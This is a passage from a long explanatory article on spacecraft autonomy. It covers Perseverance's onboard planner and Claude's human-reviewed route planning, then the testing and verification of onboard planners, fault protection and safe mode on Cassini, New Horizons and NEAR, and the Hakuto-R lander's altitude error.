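Scientists worried that a new system would spoil their observations. The planner's team told them that the software could change the time of an observation but not its content, and only within the times the scientists allowed. Instrument teams could also restrict the timing of any observation that needed it. The planner team's strongest argument was that the software would save energy. Perseverance's power comes from radioactive decay and falls a little every year, so savings become more valuable as the rover ages.

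The first version of the planner in routine use was deliberately limited. Activities could shrink or start early, but they stayed in order. The mission later allowed reordering and optional activities, and the last of the planned ground features arrived in May 2024. For about six months, a planner specialist sat with the ground team on every shift to explain the planner's behaviour.

The team also agreed in advance on when it would reconsider or stop using the planner. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but repeated shifts of eight hours or more for single-sol plans would prompt a review. The team expected to return to fixed sequences at the first hint of a heating problem. By March 2025, a single-sol plan took less than six hours on average.

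Experienced operators assumed that the rover would start activities at times that required less heating, and were surprised when it did not. Hazelrig and colleagues trained them to expect an activity to start at the earliest allowed time about nine times out of ten. The ground software then gained a tool that narrows the allowed start windows to save energy.

Early successes probably did more than the course to win people over. About a week after the planner took over, the mission used it for collecting samples, which some had predicted would never happen because the task was too complex and risky. One scientist, whose optional film of dust devils had run two hours early and at a better time of day, concluded that "'optional' is our friend". Hazelrig and colleagues concede that the planner's failures can shake experienced operators, because the causes are harder to see than a simple command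 error. They think people accept this only because the benefits are large.

### Routes planned with Claude

Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic, chose the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Human planners normally lay out the waypoints, and they do it carefully because a mistake can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

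Claude planned the route on Earth, using orbital images and elevation data. It built the route in segments of about 10 metres and wrote it in the command language human planners use. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* adds that Claude reviewed its waypoints and edited them for safety.

The engineers checked both routes in the rover simulation and made minor changes, which Payload, a space news outlet, attributes to images that Claude had not seen. The two drives covered about 400 metres in two and a half hours, including 246 metres on the second day. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve route-planning time.

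Claude and the engineers chose the route on the ground, but Perseverance could still leave it to avoid an unexpected hazard. The rover does most of its driving with AutoNav, navigation software that looks for obstacles as the rover moves and finds a way around them. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how human planners used an animation after the second drive to review why the rover took one path and not another. The Onboard Planner had no part in choosing the route, since its authority over a drive is limited to the start and stop times.

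The further Perseverance drives, the less certain its estimate of its position becomes, and a route drawn on an orbital map is safe only if the rover can locate itself on that map. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that people on Earth had to correct the estimate, which took a full exchange of messages with Mars and limited how far AutoNav could drive the rover without help.

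## Testing onboard planners and reconstructing their decisions

Engineers usually run a command sequence on a ground testbed before they send it, but they cannot do this with a plan that the spacecraft has yet to generate. Nayak and colleagues describe this as one reason people saw Remote Agent as risky, because after an unexpected failure it could produce a sequence that nobody had run.

The developers responded by testing the software that writes the plan. A planner can only combine the activities in its model, under that model's constraints. Engineers can check whether the model is right, whether the planner obeys it, and whether the plans stay acceptable as goals, faults and timings vary. But each test covers only one of a huge number of possible plans, so engineers must choose tests whose results are likely to hold for the untested plans.

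### Remote Agent's pyramid of testbeds

Deep Space 1's most realistic testbeds used spare flight hardware, ran no faster than real time, and were in heavy demand. On one of them, the Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran most tests on simple testbeds and a few on the realistic ones, an arrangement it called a pyramid.

| Testbed | Equipment | Speed | Tests |
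|---|---|---|---|
| Babybeds | Ordinary processors and the team's own simulators | 7 times real time | Hundreds of variations |
| Radbed | Flight processor and the team's own simulators | Real time | Shared the babybeds' tests |
| Papabed | Flight processor, data bus and memory, with the project's simulators | Real time | Six likely or high-impact failure scenarios |
| Hotbench and DS1 testbed | Flight computers and spare flight hardware | Real time | Expected scenarios, timing, spacecraft safety |

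The team could rely on the simple testbeds because Remote Agent exchanged commands and readings with the spacecraft through the same interfaces on every testbed. Better testbeds responded more accurately, but the range of possible responses stayed the same.

The tests started from the 12-hour and six-day scenarios then planned for the flight. The team varied the goals, the timing and severity of faults, and the flight software's responses. It gave the planner about 200 combinations of goals and starting conditions, tested Livingstone on hundreds of the most likely failures, and ran 20 scenarios with all the parts together. An automated tool could run all the tests in about a week, and the team repeated them after each major release.

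Nayak and colleagues report that this work found more than 800 bugs in six months. Havelund and colleagues give a lower figure, 100 to 200 in 18 months, perhaps because they counted only formal reports. The six papabed scenarios that followed revealed no bugs.

Every fix weakened the evidence from earlier tests, because those tests had been run on the old version. The board that began reviewing changes in January 1999 received 66 requests and rejected 18 (27%). The rejection rate rose as the flight approached, reaching eight of the last 20 requests.

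### A failure that depended on three values

The team generated planner tests by listing the parameters that defined a scenario and including every pair of parameter values in at least one test. This pairwise method needs relatively few tests and can catch a failure that depends on one tested value or on two together. Most of the 211 problem reports on the planner during 1998 came from these tests.

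In early 1999, the team came across more planner problems outside these tests, which led to 22 change requests. In most cases, the planner followed its model but its search ran out of time. One such failure depended on the combination of the time needed to start the ion engine, the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid, and the time left before the next window for navigation pictures.

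This example, with invented numbers, shows how pairwise tests can miss such a failure. Each of the three quantities has three possible values, which makes 27 combinations. The nine tests below include every pair of values. Each cell gives the number of minutes before the picture window opens.

| Engine start-up | 20-minute turn | 40-minute turn | 60-minute turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 120 | 60 | 90 |
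| 20 minutes | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 120 | 60 |

Suppose the planner's search gets stuck only when the start-up and the turn exactly fill the time before the window. This happens with a 20-minute start-up, a 40-minute turn and a window 60 minutes away, and with a 30-minute start-up, a 60-minute turn and a window 90 minutes away. The table contains every pair of values from these two combinations but neither full combination, so the planner passes all nine tests.

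The real quantities could also take any value in between, which made the dangerous cases even easier to miss. Nayak and colleagues note that an equation relating the three quantities would have identified those cases, but the test generator did not use the structure of the planner's model.

Unexpectedly long turns and a change of scenario made the problem worse. The tests were designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The switch to a two-day scenario had also removed much of the spare time between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more.

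It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful interactions and then tested the most important variable, the time at which the planner might have to replan. Using their knowledge of the model, team members identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They ran 88 tests at, near and between those times because they expected plans starting between two such times to be alike. The tests revealed two more bugs. From the results, the team estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, and they prepared procedures in case that happened.

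The 0.5% applies to one scenario with particular inputs, which the flight did not exactly match. It is not the share of tests that failed, since even one failure in 88 would be more than 1%, and it does not measure the chance of a bad plan.

### Random variations on Earth Observing-1

The team that tested CASPER and its executive, SCL, for Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) also started from an expected scenario. Cichy, Chien and colleagues calculate in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* that complete testing would have needed over 68 billion cases, even with only two values for each parameter. Each case took a few hours on average.

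The team instead varied the parameters at random around their expected values. For example, an image normally took 8 seconds, give or take 2. Values outside that range but within 5 seconds either side were off-nominal, and the extremes were 0 and 60 seconds. In the ordinary random tests, about 95% of values were nominal or off-nominal, while other sets included more extreme values. Another set changed conditions while a plan was running, sometimes at moments unrelated to any command.

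Random tests can produce harmful combinations of values that nobody has thought of, including combinations of three or more, but they may never produce a rare one. In the first six months, the team simulated more than six years of operations, but each test case covered a week, so this was only a little over 300 cases.

The main simulator checked activities against CASPER's own model, so it could not detect a wrong limit in that model. The team therefore built a separate safety monitor without using CASPER's or SCL's model. It checked the software's commands against the constraints from the safety review. Engineers also gave CASPER old observation requests and compared its commands with those that ground controllers had sent. A difference in the order of commands could mean that CASPER's model was missing a constraint.

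Before a new version of EO-1's software could fly, it had to run without a detected failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on single-board computers, and a week on the flight testbeds. With little time for testing, the team put the satellite's safety first and accepted that it might miss some images. In February 2005, EO-1 lost 11 images because of a faulty repair that even the independent safety monitor would probably have accepted, since cancelling an observation breaks no safety constraint.

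### Single functions and real plans on Perseverance

JPL aimed most tests of Perseverance's onboard planner at single functions, such as heating, energy limits or the handover from one plan to the next, because it decided that tests based mainly on scenarios would not be enough. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the rover is much more complex than EO-1, its surroundings vary more, and its activities are harder to predict. Each new schedule during the day can also lead to a different outcome.

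The campaign's 182 test cases produced 59 problem reports. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) counts 57 anomalies for the planner's first release alone. The team resolved each one with a software fix or a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Several critical anomalies involved heating, partly because the planner had to estimate how far heat had spread through a device that had not finished warming up.

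One test checked what happens when an activity fails. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run if C had finished or had never been scheduled, and E depended on D in the same way. When an engineer forced A to fail, the planner dropped C but still ran D and E. The rover's drives were to use this structure so that one failure would not cancel every later activity.

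In another test, activity B could run if activity A had succeeded or if activity X was not on the schedule, but the plan contained no activity X. Under the requirements, the planner must treat any condition on a nonexistent activity as false, so B could run only if A had succeeded. A simple reading of the condition would have let B run whatever happened to A. The rule prevents a mistyped reference from permitting an activity.

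Tests like these can show that a function follows its stated rules in the tested cases, but they may miss problems that arise when many functions work together. To look for such problems, engineers converted plans that had already run on Mars, from sols 100 to 600, into the new format and ran them in simulation with the planner in control. The rover's records also supplied realistic activity durations, temperatures and battery levels.

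Because the team had these plans, it dropped a formal programme of Monte Carlo tests, which would have run the planner many times under randomly chosen conditions. Reich and Chien note that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. But operators had written the old plans for fixed start times, so the plans could not show how people would use the planner's new flexibility.

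### What engineers could prove

Tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's highly verified avionics software, and 0.2 for leading software companies. At those rates, Perseverance's planner, with roughly 56,000 lines, would have entered service with about six to 11 defects. Reich and Chien count six planner anomalies in flight by early 2025, although an anomaly need not come from a code defect.

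JPL proved that Perseverance's planner always finishes building a schedule, whatever its input. This is because the planner considers a limited number of activities, never goes back to one it has placed, and does a limited amount of work on each. To ensure this, the developers replaced one method of calculating heating times, a numerical search, with a lookup table. The proof does not guarantee that the schedule is good or that the planner finishes soon enough to be useful, so the team had to estimate and measure running times separately.

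Errors that depend on the order in which parallel threads run are especially hard to find by testing. A model checker looks for them by exploring every order in which the threads could run in a simplified model of the program. If an order violates a property that engineers have specified, the checker lists the steps that led to the violation.

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used a model checker named SPIN on the core of Remote Agent's executive. Before a task relied on a condition, such as the camera being on, it locked that condition so that no other task could change it. A monitoring thread compared the locks with the spacecraft's current state. The researchers specified two properties:

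- Every task must release its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must stop.

Turning about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. SPIN then explored each version of the model, which had up to 200,000 states, in at most about 20 seconds.

The study found five errors. One violated the first property, because a task interrupted while releasing a lock could end without releasing it. Three violated the second property, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The developers acknowledged that they probably would not have found these errors through testing.

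One of the errors was that the monitoring thread could miss a change that arrived just before the thread went to sleep. The deadlock in flight two years later followed the same pattern. The researchers suggested adding a critical section.

The flight error was in a different part of the executive, which the developers wrote after the 1997 study. Havelund and colleagues were evaluating model checking, not approving Remote Agent for flight, and lacked the resources to check the whole executive. More than 300 hours of conventional tests on JPL's flight system testbed did not reveal the flight error. Those tests did not control the order in which threads ran, so they might never have produced the order that triggered the error.

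After the flight, the same research group gave itself a weekend to find the error without knowing where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who did not know which of these lines looked wrong, built a model from them, and on Sunday morning the model checker found the deadlock. However, the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspected error than that it can find one by searching a whole program.

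Model checking guarantees only that the model has the properties that engineers specify. In 1997, the researchers simplified the code by hand and did not prove that every error in the code would also appear in the model. Chien adds that the specified properties may themselves be wrong, and that time, resources and geometry are hard to represent. The number of possibilities can also grow exponentially with the size of the program, and the work requires specialists. Most of the missions Chien surveys therefore limited formal methods to automated code analysers, which look for common programming errors. JPL used such analysers on Perseverance's planner.

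### Predicting the next schedule

Before sending a plan to Perseverance, operators run it through Copilot, the scheduling tool on Earth, and then through the simulation of the flight software. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that simulating only the most likely version of the sol is usually enough because the rover's normal operating limits rule out most alternatives. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, three instruments share the rover's mast, and operators cannot use the mast while the arm is placing an instrument. The rover may still depart from the predicted schedule, and its existing protections have to deal with any harmful departures. The team considered the simulation so important that a simulation fault leaving a gap in command checking could have been a reason to return to fixed sequences.

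JPL has also experimented with a tool that shows operators many simulated runs of the same plan and how often an activity fails or changes places with another, as mentioned in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020).

Castano and colleagues propose a more extensive system for future deep-space missions. Operators would specify how much task durations, power use and scientific conditions might vary, and a simulator would run the plan many times with different values. The software would then group similar outcomes and show how likely each group is. For example, 70% of runs might complete every observation of a moon, 25% might skip the last one to save energy, and 5% might end in a fault. Operators would treat the first two outcomes as normal, even though the plans differ. The percentages would be only as accurate as the assumptions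 about what can vary, and the simulations would not show failures missing from the model.

### Finding out why an activity was dropped

If a planner schedules an activity at an unsuitable time, operators can usually work out which constraint is missing from the plan. Explaining why the planner left an activity out is harder. For Perseverance, JPL developed Crosscheck, a tool that finds the cause by rerunning the scheduler with fewer activities. This works because the scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards.

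Suppose the activity with the 16th-highest priority is missing. Crosscheck first tries to schedule it after only the top eight activities, and it fits. It then tries the top 12, where the activity does not fit, the top ten, where it does, and the top 11, where it does not, so the 11th activity caused the conflict. This binary search takes four attempts, whereas adding one activity at a time would take 11. Operators now know that changing activities 12 to 15 will not remove this conflict, although one of those activities may cause another conflict later.

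Next, Crosscheck looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. For example, an observation might have to start between 10:00 and 12:00 but also follow a drive that ends at 12:30. Either constraint can be met alone, but no start time satisfies both. Operators can fix this by letting the observation start later or scheduling the drive earlier. Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans the smallest conflicting set has never contained more than three constraints.

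If the constraints do leave a possible start time, the cause may be energy, peak power, sleep or heating. If energy is short, operators can see a list of earlier activities ranked by energy use. Crosscheck identifies the conflict, but people must decide which activity matters more. In weekly trials, users could usually tell what to change from the tool's notes, though some of its scheduling terms were unfamiliar.

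To explain a decision made on Mars, the team also needs to know the planner's initial conditions, which the rover sends back in a summary of its schedules. On Earth, a tool called test_gen runs the same scheduling code with those conditions and records every step. The rover does not send this full record because it can build as many as 55 schedules in a sol, and the extra data would use too much of its limited transmission capacity.

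Rerunning the planner with the recorded conditions avoids the problem that misled Remote Agent's team in 1999, when the planner on the ground had a different asteroid file from the one onboard. A rerun can show why the planner dropped an activity given its state estimate, but not whether that estimate was right. If a faulty sensor made a warm motor appear cold, the rerun would use the same false temperature and drop the same activity.

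Castano and colleagues also propose comparing the plan the spacecraft carried out with simulations of similar plans. This could reveal a weakening battery that the planner had worked around. If the battery ended the day with less charge than in simulations of the same activities, engineers would know to investigate, even though the spacecraft had finished its work.

JPL tested mock-ups of these tools in a multi-day exercise in which operators managed a simulated tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. The operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. Early user studies had also shown the value of an "autonomy engineer", someone who understands both the onboard software and traditional operations and can explain one in terms of the other. The exercise suggests that people can use the proposed tools, but because these were mock-ups, JPL could not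 measure how reliably the finished software would reveal a hidden fault.

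## Safe mode and the manoeuvres that must not stop

Remote Agent, CASPER and Perseverance's planner all flew on spacecraft that kept their conventional fault protection. Most missions have fault protection but no onboard planner, so their spacecraft rely mainly on preset responses to handle a fault before the ground can help.

### From a high reading to safe mode

Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual design of a fault monitor. The monitor compares a measurement with a limit and counts consecutive readings beyond it. It requests a response only when this persistence count reaches a set number, so a brief glitch does not trigger one. The count can also give a device time to settle after switching on, or let another monitor react first.

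Suppose a monitor checks the pressure in a fuel tank once a second and responds only after ten high readings in a row. If a noisy sensor gives three high readings and then a normal one, the count returns to zero. If a valve has stuck open, the tenth high reading makes the monitor close a second valve. Morgan notes that on Cassini, a valve that failed to close could have raised the pressure to a catastrophic level before the readings reached Earth.

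A subsystem's own software deals with faults that do not affect other subsystems, and the main computer handles the rest. If one of Cassini's three generators had short-circuited, for example, the power system would have isolated all three, turned off non-essential equipment and restored the voltage. The main computer would then have reconnected the two healthy generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

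A spacecraft entering safe mode turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe and switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries less data but needs less accurate pointing. If Cassini received no command for several days, its software treated the radio link as failed. The spacecraft entered safe mode, waited 15 hours, and then tried its spare radio units in turn, pausing for five to seven hours after each change so that controllers could try to make contact. It repeated this cycle until a command arrived. Engineers make other responses self-limiting, meaning they switch off after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running indefinitely.

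### The days lost to a false alarm

*Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses a record of 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft. It counts the time lost from when a spacecraft enters safe mode until it resumes normal work, including the wait for the next contact, the investigation, the correction and the signal's travel time. A false alarm takes nearly as long to resolve as a real fault, because controllers still have to establish that nothing is broken.

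Suppose a probe one light-hour away contacts Earth every three days, and a badly chosen limit triggers a false alarm that puts it into safe mode six hours after a contact. The next contact is 66 hours later, and the signal takes an hour to arrive. Controllers spend a day studying the data and half a day preparing commands, which take another hour to reach the probe. By then the probe has been in safe mode for 104 hours, or more than four days. A probe with an ion engine may have to thrust for weeks or months at a time, so the lost thrust can make its journey longer.

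Controllers sometimes have to act before a spacecraft has fully recovered from safe mode. In September 2007, a power switch tripped and put Cassini into safe mode close to its flyby of Saturn's moon Iapetus. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation* describes how the team then corrected the spacecraft's course by direct command, with no background sequence running and the reaction wheels still off. The team had rehearsed the same failure in 2006, and NASA credits the rehearsal with helping the team recover nearly all the science from the flyby.

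### Cassini's orders to carry on at Saturn

Cassini could not wait in safe mode when it reached Saturn. On 30 June 2004, it had to fire its main engine for 96.4 minutes to enter the planned orbit. Harwood (2004), in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation*, reports that any usable orbit required a burn of more than 85 minutes. Recovery from safe mode would have taken at least 48 hours, and by then Cassini would have flown past the planet.

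Engineers therefore made the burn a critical sequence, one of only three in the mission. When a fault response interferes with an ordinary sequence, the spacecraft cancels the sequence and does not restart it by itself. A critical sequence instead pauses until the response has finished, then continues. Morgan explains that until the critical event is over, completing it takes priority over the spacecraft's safety.

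Before the burn, engineers disabled every fault monitor that was not needed to complete it, including those on the radio and the main computer. The attitude control computer could finish the burn without either. If one of the remaining monitors detected a fault, such as too little thrust, the software would:

1. stop the engine and try to correct the fault;
2. return to the last marked point in the sequence;
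3. resend the commands needed to prepare the spacecraft from that point;
4. restart the burn on the second engine.

The first engine would need at least two hours to cool before it could fire again, but the second could start about ten minutes after the shutdown. If the first engine had failed after 40 minutes, the second would have had to burn for roughly the remaining 56. Cassini had seven hours to complete the burn. Lead spacecraft engineer Julie Webster told Harwood that the team might not like the resulting orbit, but the spacecraft would get into orbit.

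The team tested these responses by injecting faults into a simulator. According to Astronomy, the real burn lasted 97 minutes, almost exactly as planned, so the flight did not test the switch to the second engine.

### New Horizons and its single flyby

An orbiter that enters safe mode during a flyby usually gets another chance to observe on a later pass. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice around its 71st close pass of Jupiter in April 2025, and JPL reports that the probe's instruments stayed off for the rest of that pass. New Horizons would pass Pluto only once, on 14 July 2015, and could not go back for anything it missed.

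New Horizons could not pause as Cassini could, because its chance to make the planned observations would pass within minutes or hours. *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, by Rogers and Flanigan, describes a nine-day sequence that began seven days before the closest approach to Pluto. Controllers would put the probe into "Encounter State" for the whole sequence. Normally, a serious fault suspended the sequence and put the probe into safe mode. In Encounter State, the sequence kept running after a fault so that as many observations as possible could be saved. Both onboard computers stored a copy of the sequence in permanent memory in case one reset or failed.

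A reset would still interrupt the work for about seven minutes. The team therefore planned several observations for each essential science goal, far enough apart that one reset could not spoil them all. Less important goals got backups only where time and data storage allowed.

The probe rehearsed the busiest 22 hours of the sequence in flight in 2012, and a longer part of it in 2013. The team normally tested new activities only on a simulator, but considered this one too complex and too important for that. The team left out the pointed observations planned for after the probe passed behind Pluto's moon Charon, because in a rehearsal they could have turned the instruments towards the Sun.

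The team had also timed the start of the sequence so that the probe could recover from a safe mode just beforehand without losing essential observations. This precaution proved useful on 4 July. Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that writing the flyby commands to memory while compressing earlier data overloaded the main computer. The probe switched to its backup computer. Because it was not yet in Encounter State, it also entered safe mode and stopped its observations.

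NASA found a timing flaw in the commands but no hardware or software fault on the spacecraft. The diagnosis was quick, but recovery was slow because signals took nine hours to make the round trip, as SpaceNews reports. Of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, the probe lost 30, none of them essential. Some of these were lost deliberately, when mission leaders gave up the remaining early observations to concentrate on preparing for the flyby. The nine-day sequence began on schedule on 7 July.

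If the same overload had happened on 13 July under the ordinary rules, the recovery would have lasted past the closest approach. Controllers might not have known about the overload in time, because the flyby schedule given in The Space Review included more than 21 hours of planned silence while the probe pointed its instruments at Pluto and its moons.

### NEAR's aborted burn

On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR probe began a planned 15-minute burn to help it match speed with the asteroid Eros, but the main engine shut down within a fraction of a second. The board of inquiry's report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), reconstructs what followed.

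| Time after ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 second | A sideways jolt exceeds the limit and the engine stops |
| 24 seconds | The abort script cuts power to the thrusters during a turn |
| 37 seconds | Earth loses the signal |
| About 5 minutes | The solar panels still do not face the Sun, so NEAR drops to a lower safe mode |
| 38 minutes | The thrusters start firing to remove excess momentum |
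| 59 minutes | Low voltage turns off the data recorders and erases their contents |
| 8.5 hours | The last unplanned thruster firings begin |
| 27 hours | Earth regains the signal |

The software was set to stop the burn if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, a possible sign that the engine was pushing in the wrong direction. The software averaged four readings taken a hundredth of a second apart, so a short jolt could trip the limit. The engine's normal start-up jolt probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. Data from the engine's only earlier firing, in 1997, showed a similar jolt, but the team had not recognised its importance. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least used a higher limit or more filtering.

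The false alarm alone might have done little harm, because controllers had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. But NEAR had been using its larger thrusters to control its orientation during the burn, and the abort script lacked the command to return that job to the reaction wheels. The software therefore used the thrusters to start a 19-degree turn towards the safe attitude. When the script cut the thrusters' power, the wheels took over but could not stop the turn in time, and NEAR rotated past the Sun.

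About half an hour later, after the thrusters had warmed up, NEAR fired them to remove the excess momentum. The thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds afterwards. The software was still set to use them for pointing, so it fired them again to turn the spacecraft back to the Sun, which added momentum again. A fault rule then switched to the backup attitude computer, which started up with the correct setting.

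In the board's simulations, NEAR recovered soon after this switch, but in flight the trouble continued for hours. The fault rules changed computers five times because the thruster firings were lasting too long. They then reached a limit meant to prevent endless switching and stopped intervening, which also removed a check on fuel use. Some of the later firings were very long, one over 1,000 seconds, and the board thinks they used most of the lost fuel.

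NEAR lost 29 kg of fuel before it settled in a stable attitude facing the Sun. Hoffman and colleagues ran 128 simulations and found 17 defects in the attitude control software and its settings, but could not fully explain events after the first 47 minutes. They found no evidence of a hardware failure.

Controllers used the unplanned flyby on 23 December to take more than 1,000 pictures of Eros. A 24-minute burn on 3 January 1999 then put NEAR on course to return. Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar report in *NEAR Mission Design* that the probe was by then almost a million kilometres from the asteroid. It entered orbit in February 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but little or no margin.

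The team had reviewed the scripts and run the planned burn on its most realistic simulator, but had never run an abort there. A simpler simulator did not include the onboard fault rules. The team had tested those rules before launch, but with earlier versions of the attitude software. When engineers later simulated an abort, the missing command caused trouble every time. The board blamed the lack of abort testing partly on the realistic simulator, which was hard to use and sometimes gave strange results. It judged that without the script error, NEAR could probably have used a backup burn and reached orbit in January 1999 as planned. A safe response also made matters worse for Japan's Hitomi telescope, which broke up in 2016 after its safe hold failed.

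### Test actions and earlier fault analysis

A spacecraft that could identify a fault quickly might not need to stop. *Online Tree-based Planning for Active Spacecraft Fault Estimation and Collision Avoidance* (Ragan, Riviere and colleagues, 2024) describes s-FEAST, a method developed at Caltech that chooses actions for what they will reveal about a fault.

Suppose a probe near an asteroid fires thruster A, and its measured speed changes by only half the expected amount. Either the thruster is weak or the speed sensor reads low. Firing A again would give the same reading in both cases. Firing thruster B would help identify the fault, because the full expected change would point to a weak thruster A, and half the expected change would point to the sensor. But firing B might push the probe towards the asteroid.

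The software simulates a tree of possible actions and readings. It picks an action that is likely to distinguish the faults while keeping the risk of a collision low, carries it out, updates the probability of each fault and repeats. Livingstone, the diagnosis system on Deep Space 1, chose actions to repair a fault, whereas s-FEAST also chooses actions to identify the fault. In the published experiments, however, the software was given the list of possible faults in advance, and it could misdiagnose a fault missing from that list.

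Caltech's *New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* reports successful trials of s-FEAST on a ground vehicle and on a model spacecraft that floats on air above a flat floor. The designers intend s-FEAST for emergencies, when it would take all the spacecraft's computing power and later hand control back. Using all of it could be risky on a real mission. On Earth Observing-1, software that used up one processor's time triggered a fault response that turned off the data recorder.

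A related method, which chooses test actions to diagnose faults, has run only in simulation. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) compares it with passive diagnosis on a simulated Mars satellite, using 500 trials for each setting. The method produced fewer wrong diagnoses and shorter delays, and errors of 10% in the fault model made little difference. Its advantage shrank when the satellite could devote less of its control authority to the tests.

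Passive diagnosis has been used more in space. Stottler Henke's *Dis-MAESTRO* describes software that detected and diagnosed faults in a small satellite's power system during an 18-month experiment that began in February 2022. The satellite stayed aboard the International Space Station throughout, so the software did not have to keep a free-flying spacecraft safe.

Other work looks for weaknesses before launch. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, from August 2026, describes a trial on the early design of HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which a hub and eight small satellites will study turbulence in the solar wind. Engineers often add fault management after designing the normal system. For HelioSwarm, the company Qualtech Systems built a model of the spacecraft and used it to generate lists of possible failures and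 their effects. It also produced fault trees, which show how component failures could combine to cause a larger one, and suggestions for where to place sensors.

This was a design exercise, and the tools have not yet handled a fault on HelioSwarm in flight. They could reveal a component that no sensor monitors, but they would find an error like NEAR's missing command only if engineers also included the abort script in the model.

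## Landers that misjudged their height or touchdown

Unlike NEAR, which had time and fuel to recover from its false alarm, a lander in its last few minutes has neither. It releases its parachute, fires its engines and shuts them down according to its own estimate of its height and speed. That estimate was wrong on ESA's Schiaparelli in 2016 and on the Japanese company ispace's first Hakuto-R lander in 2023. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a touchdown that had not happened. In all three cases, the lander's response would have been correct if the estimate had been right.

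### How a lander estimates its height

An inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes, which measure how fast the lander is turning, and accelerometers, which measure the acceleration caused by engines, air or a parachute. The software adds up the turning rates over time to get the lander's orientation. It then adds a calculated value for gravity to the measured acceleration, sums the result over time to get velocity, and sums the velocity to get position. This works without a view of the ground, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the vertical acceleration makes the height wrong by 450 metres after five minutes.

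A radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground along its beam, and its errors do not build up in this way. But the beam may not point straight down, so the software has to convert the distance into a height. Over flat ground, the conversion is:

height = range × cos(tilt)

A lander calculates its height from the altimeter reading and the tilt, which is the angle between the altimeter's beam and the vertical. The tilt estimate usually comes from the gyroscopes, and an error in it can produce a wrong height even when the altimeter reading is correct.

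A navigation filter combines the two sources. It predicts the next height from the inertial data, compares the prediction with the altimeter's measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Before using a measurement, the filter may test whether it is close enough to the prediction. A common form of this acceptance test is:

|z − p| ≤ k√(σₚ² + σₛ²)

Here z is the measured height, p is the predicted height, σₚ and σₛ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the sensor, and k sets how strict the test is. If the difference is within the limit, the filter uses the measurement. Otherwise it discards the measurement and keeps the prediction.

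With invented uncertainties of 80 metres for the prediction and 60 metres for the sensor, the square root is 100 metres. If k is 3, the limit is 300 metres. When the filter predicts 2,000 metres and the altimeter gives 1,800, the difference is 200 metres, so the measurement passes. The filter gives it a weight of 80² ÷ (80² + 60²), or 64%, and moves the estimate to 1,872 metres. A false reading of 9,000 metres fails the test and doesn't change the estimate.

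If the lander is at 5,000 metres but the filter still predicts 2,000, the filter discards the altimeter's correct reading because it differs from the prediction by ten times the limit. The prediction remains uncorrected, so the next correct reading fails as well. The test can detect that the two sources disagree, but it always rejects the altimeter reading, even when the prediction is wrong.

Many filters increase σₚ while they have no measurements to use, which gradually widens the limit. In this example, the combined uncertainty would have to grow from 100 to 1,000 metres before the filter accepted the altimeter again, and the landing might be over by then.

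### Hakuto-R Mission 1 at the crater rim

ispace's lander began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. SpaceNews reports that the inertial and laser heights had converged before the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. There the ground dropped away by about 3 km, and the laser reading rose by the same amount.

According to ispace (2023), the software mistook the jump for a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's data from then on. ispace describes this rule only in words, so its exact limit is not public. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the rule was meant to protect against hardware failure.

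Without the altimeter, the lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, and its estimated height reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly under power, which would have been correct just above the surface. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed about 83 minutes to descend the last 5 km, but it ran out of propellant first. SpaceNews reported an impact speed of more than 100 metres per second, which on the Moon implies a free fall of over 3 km.

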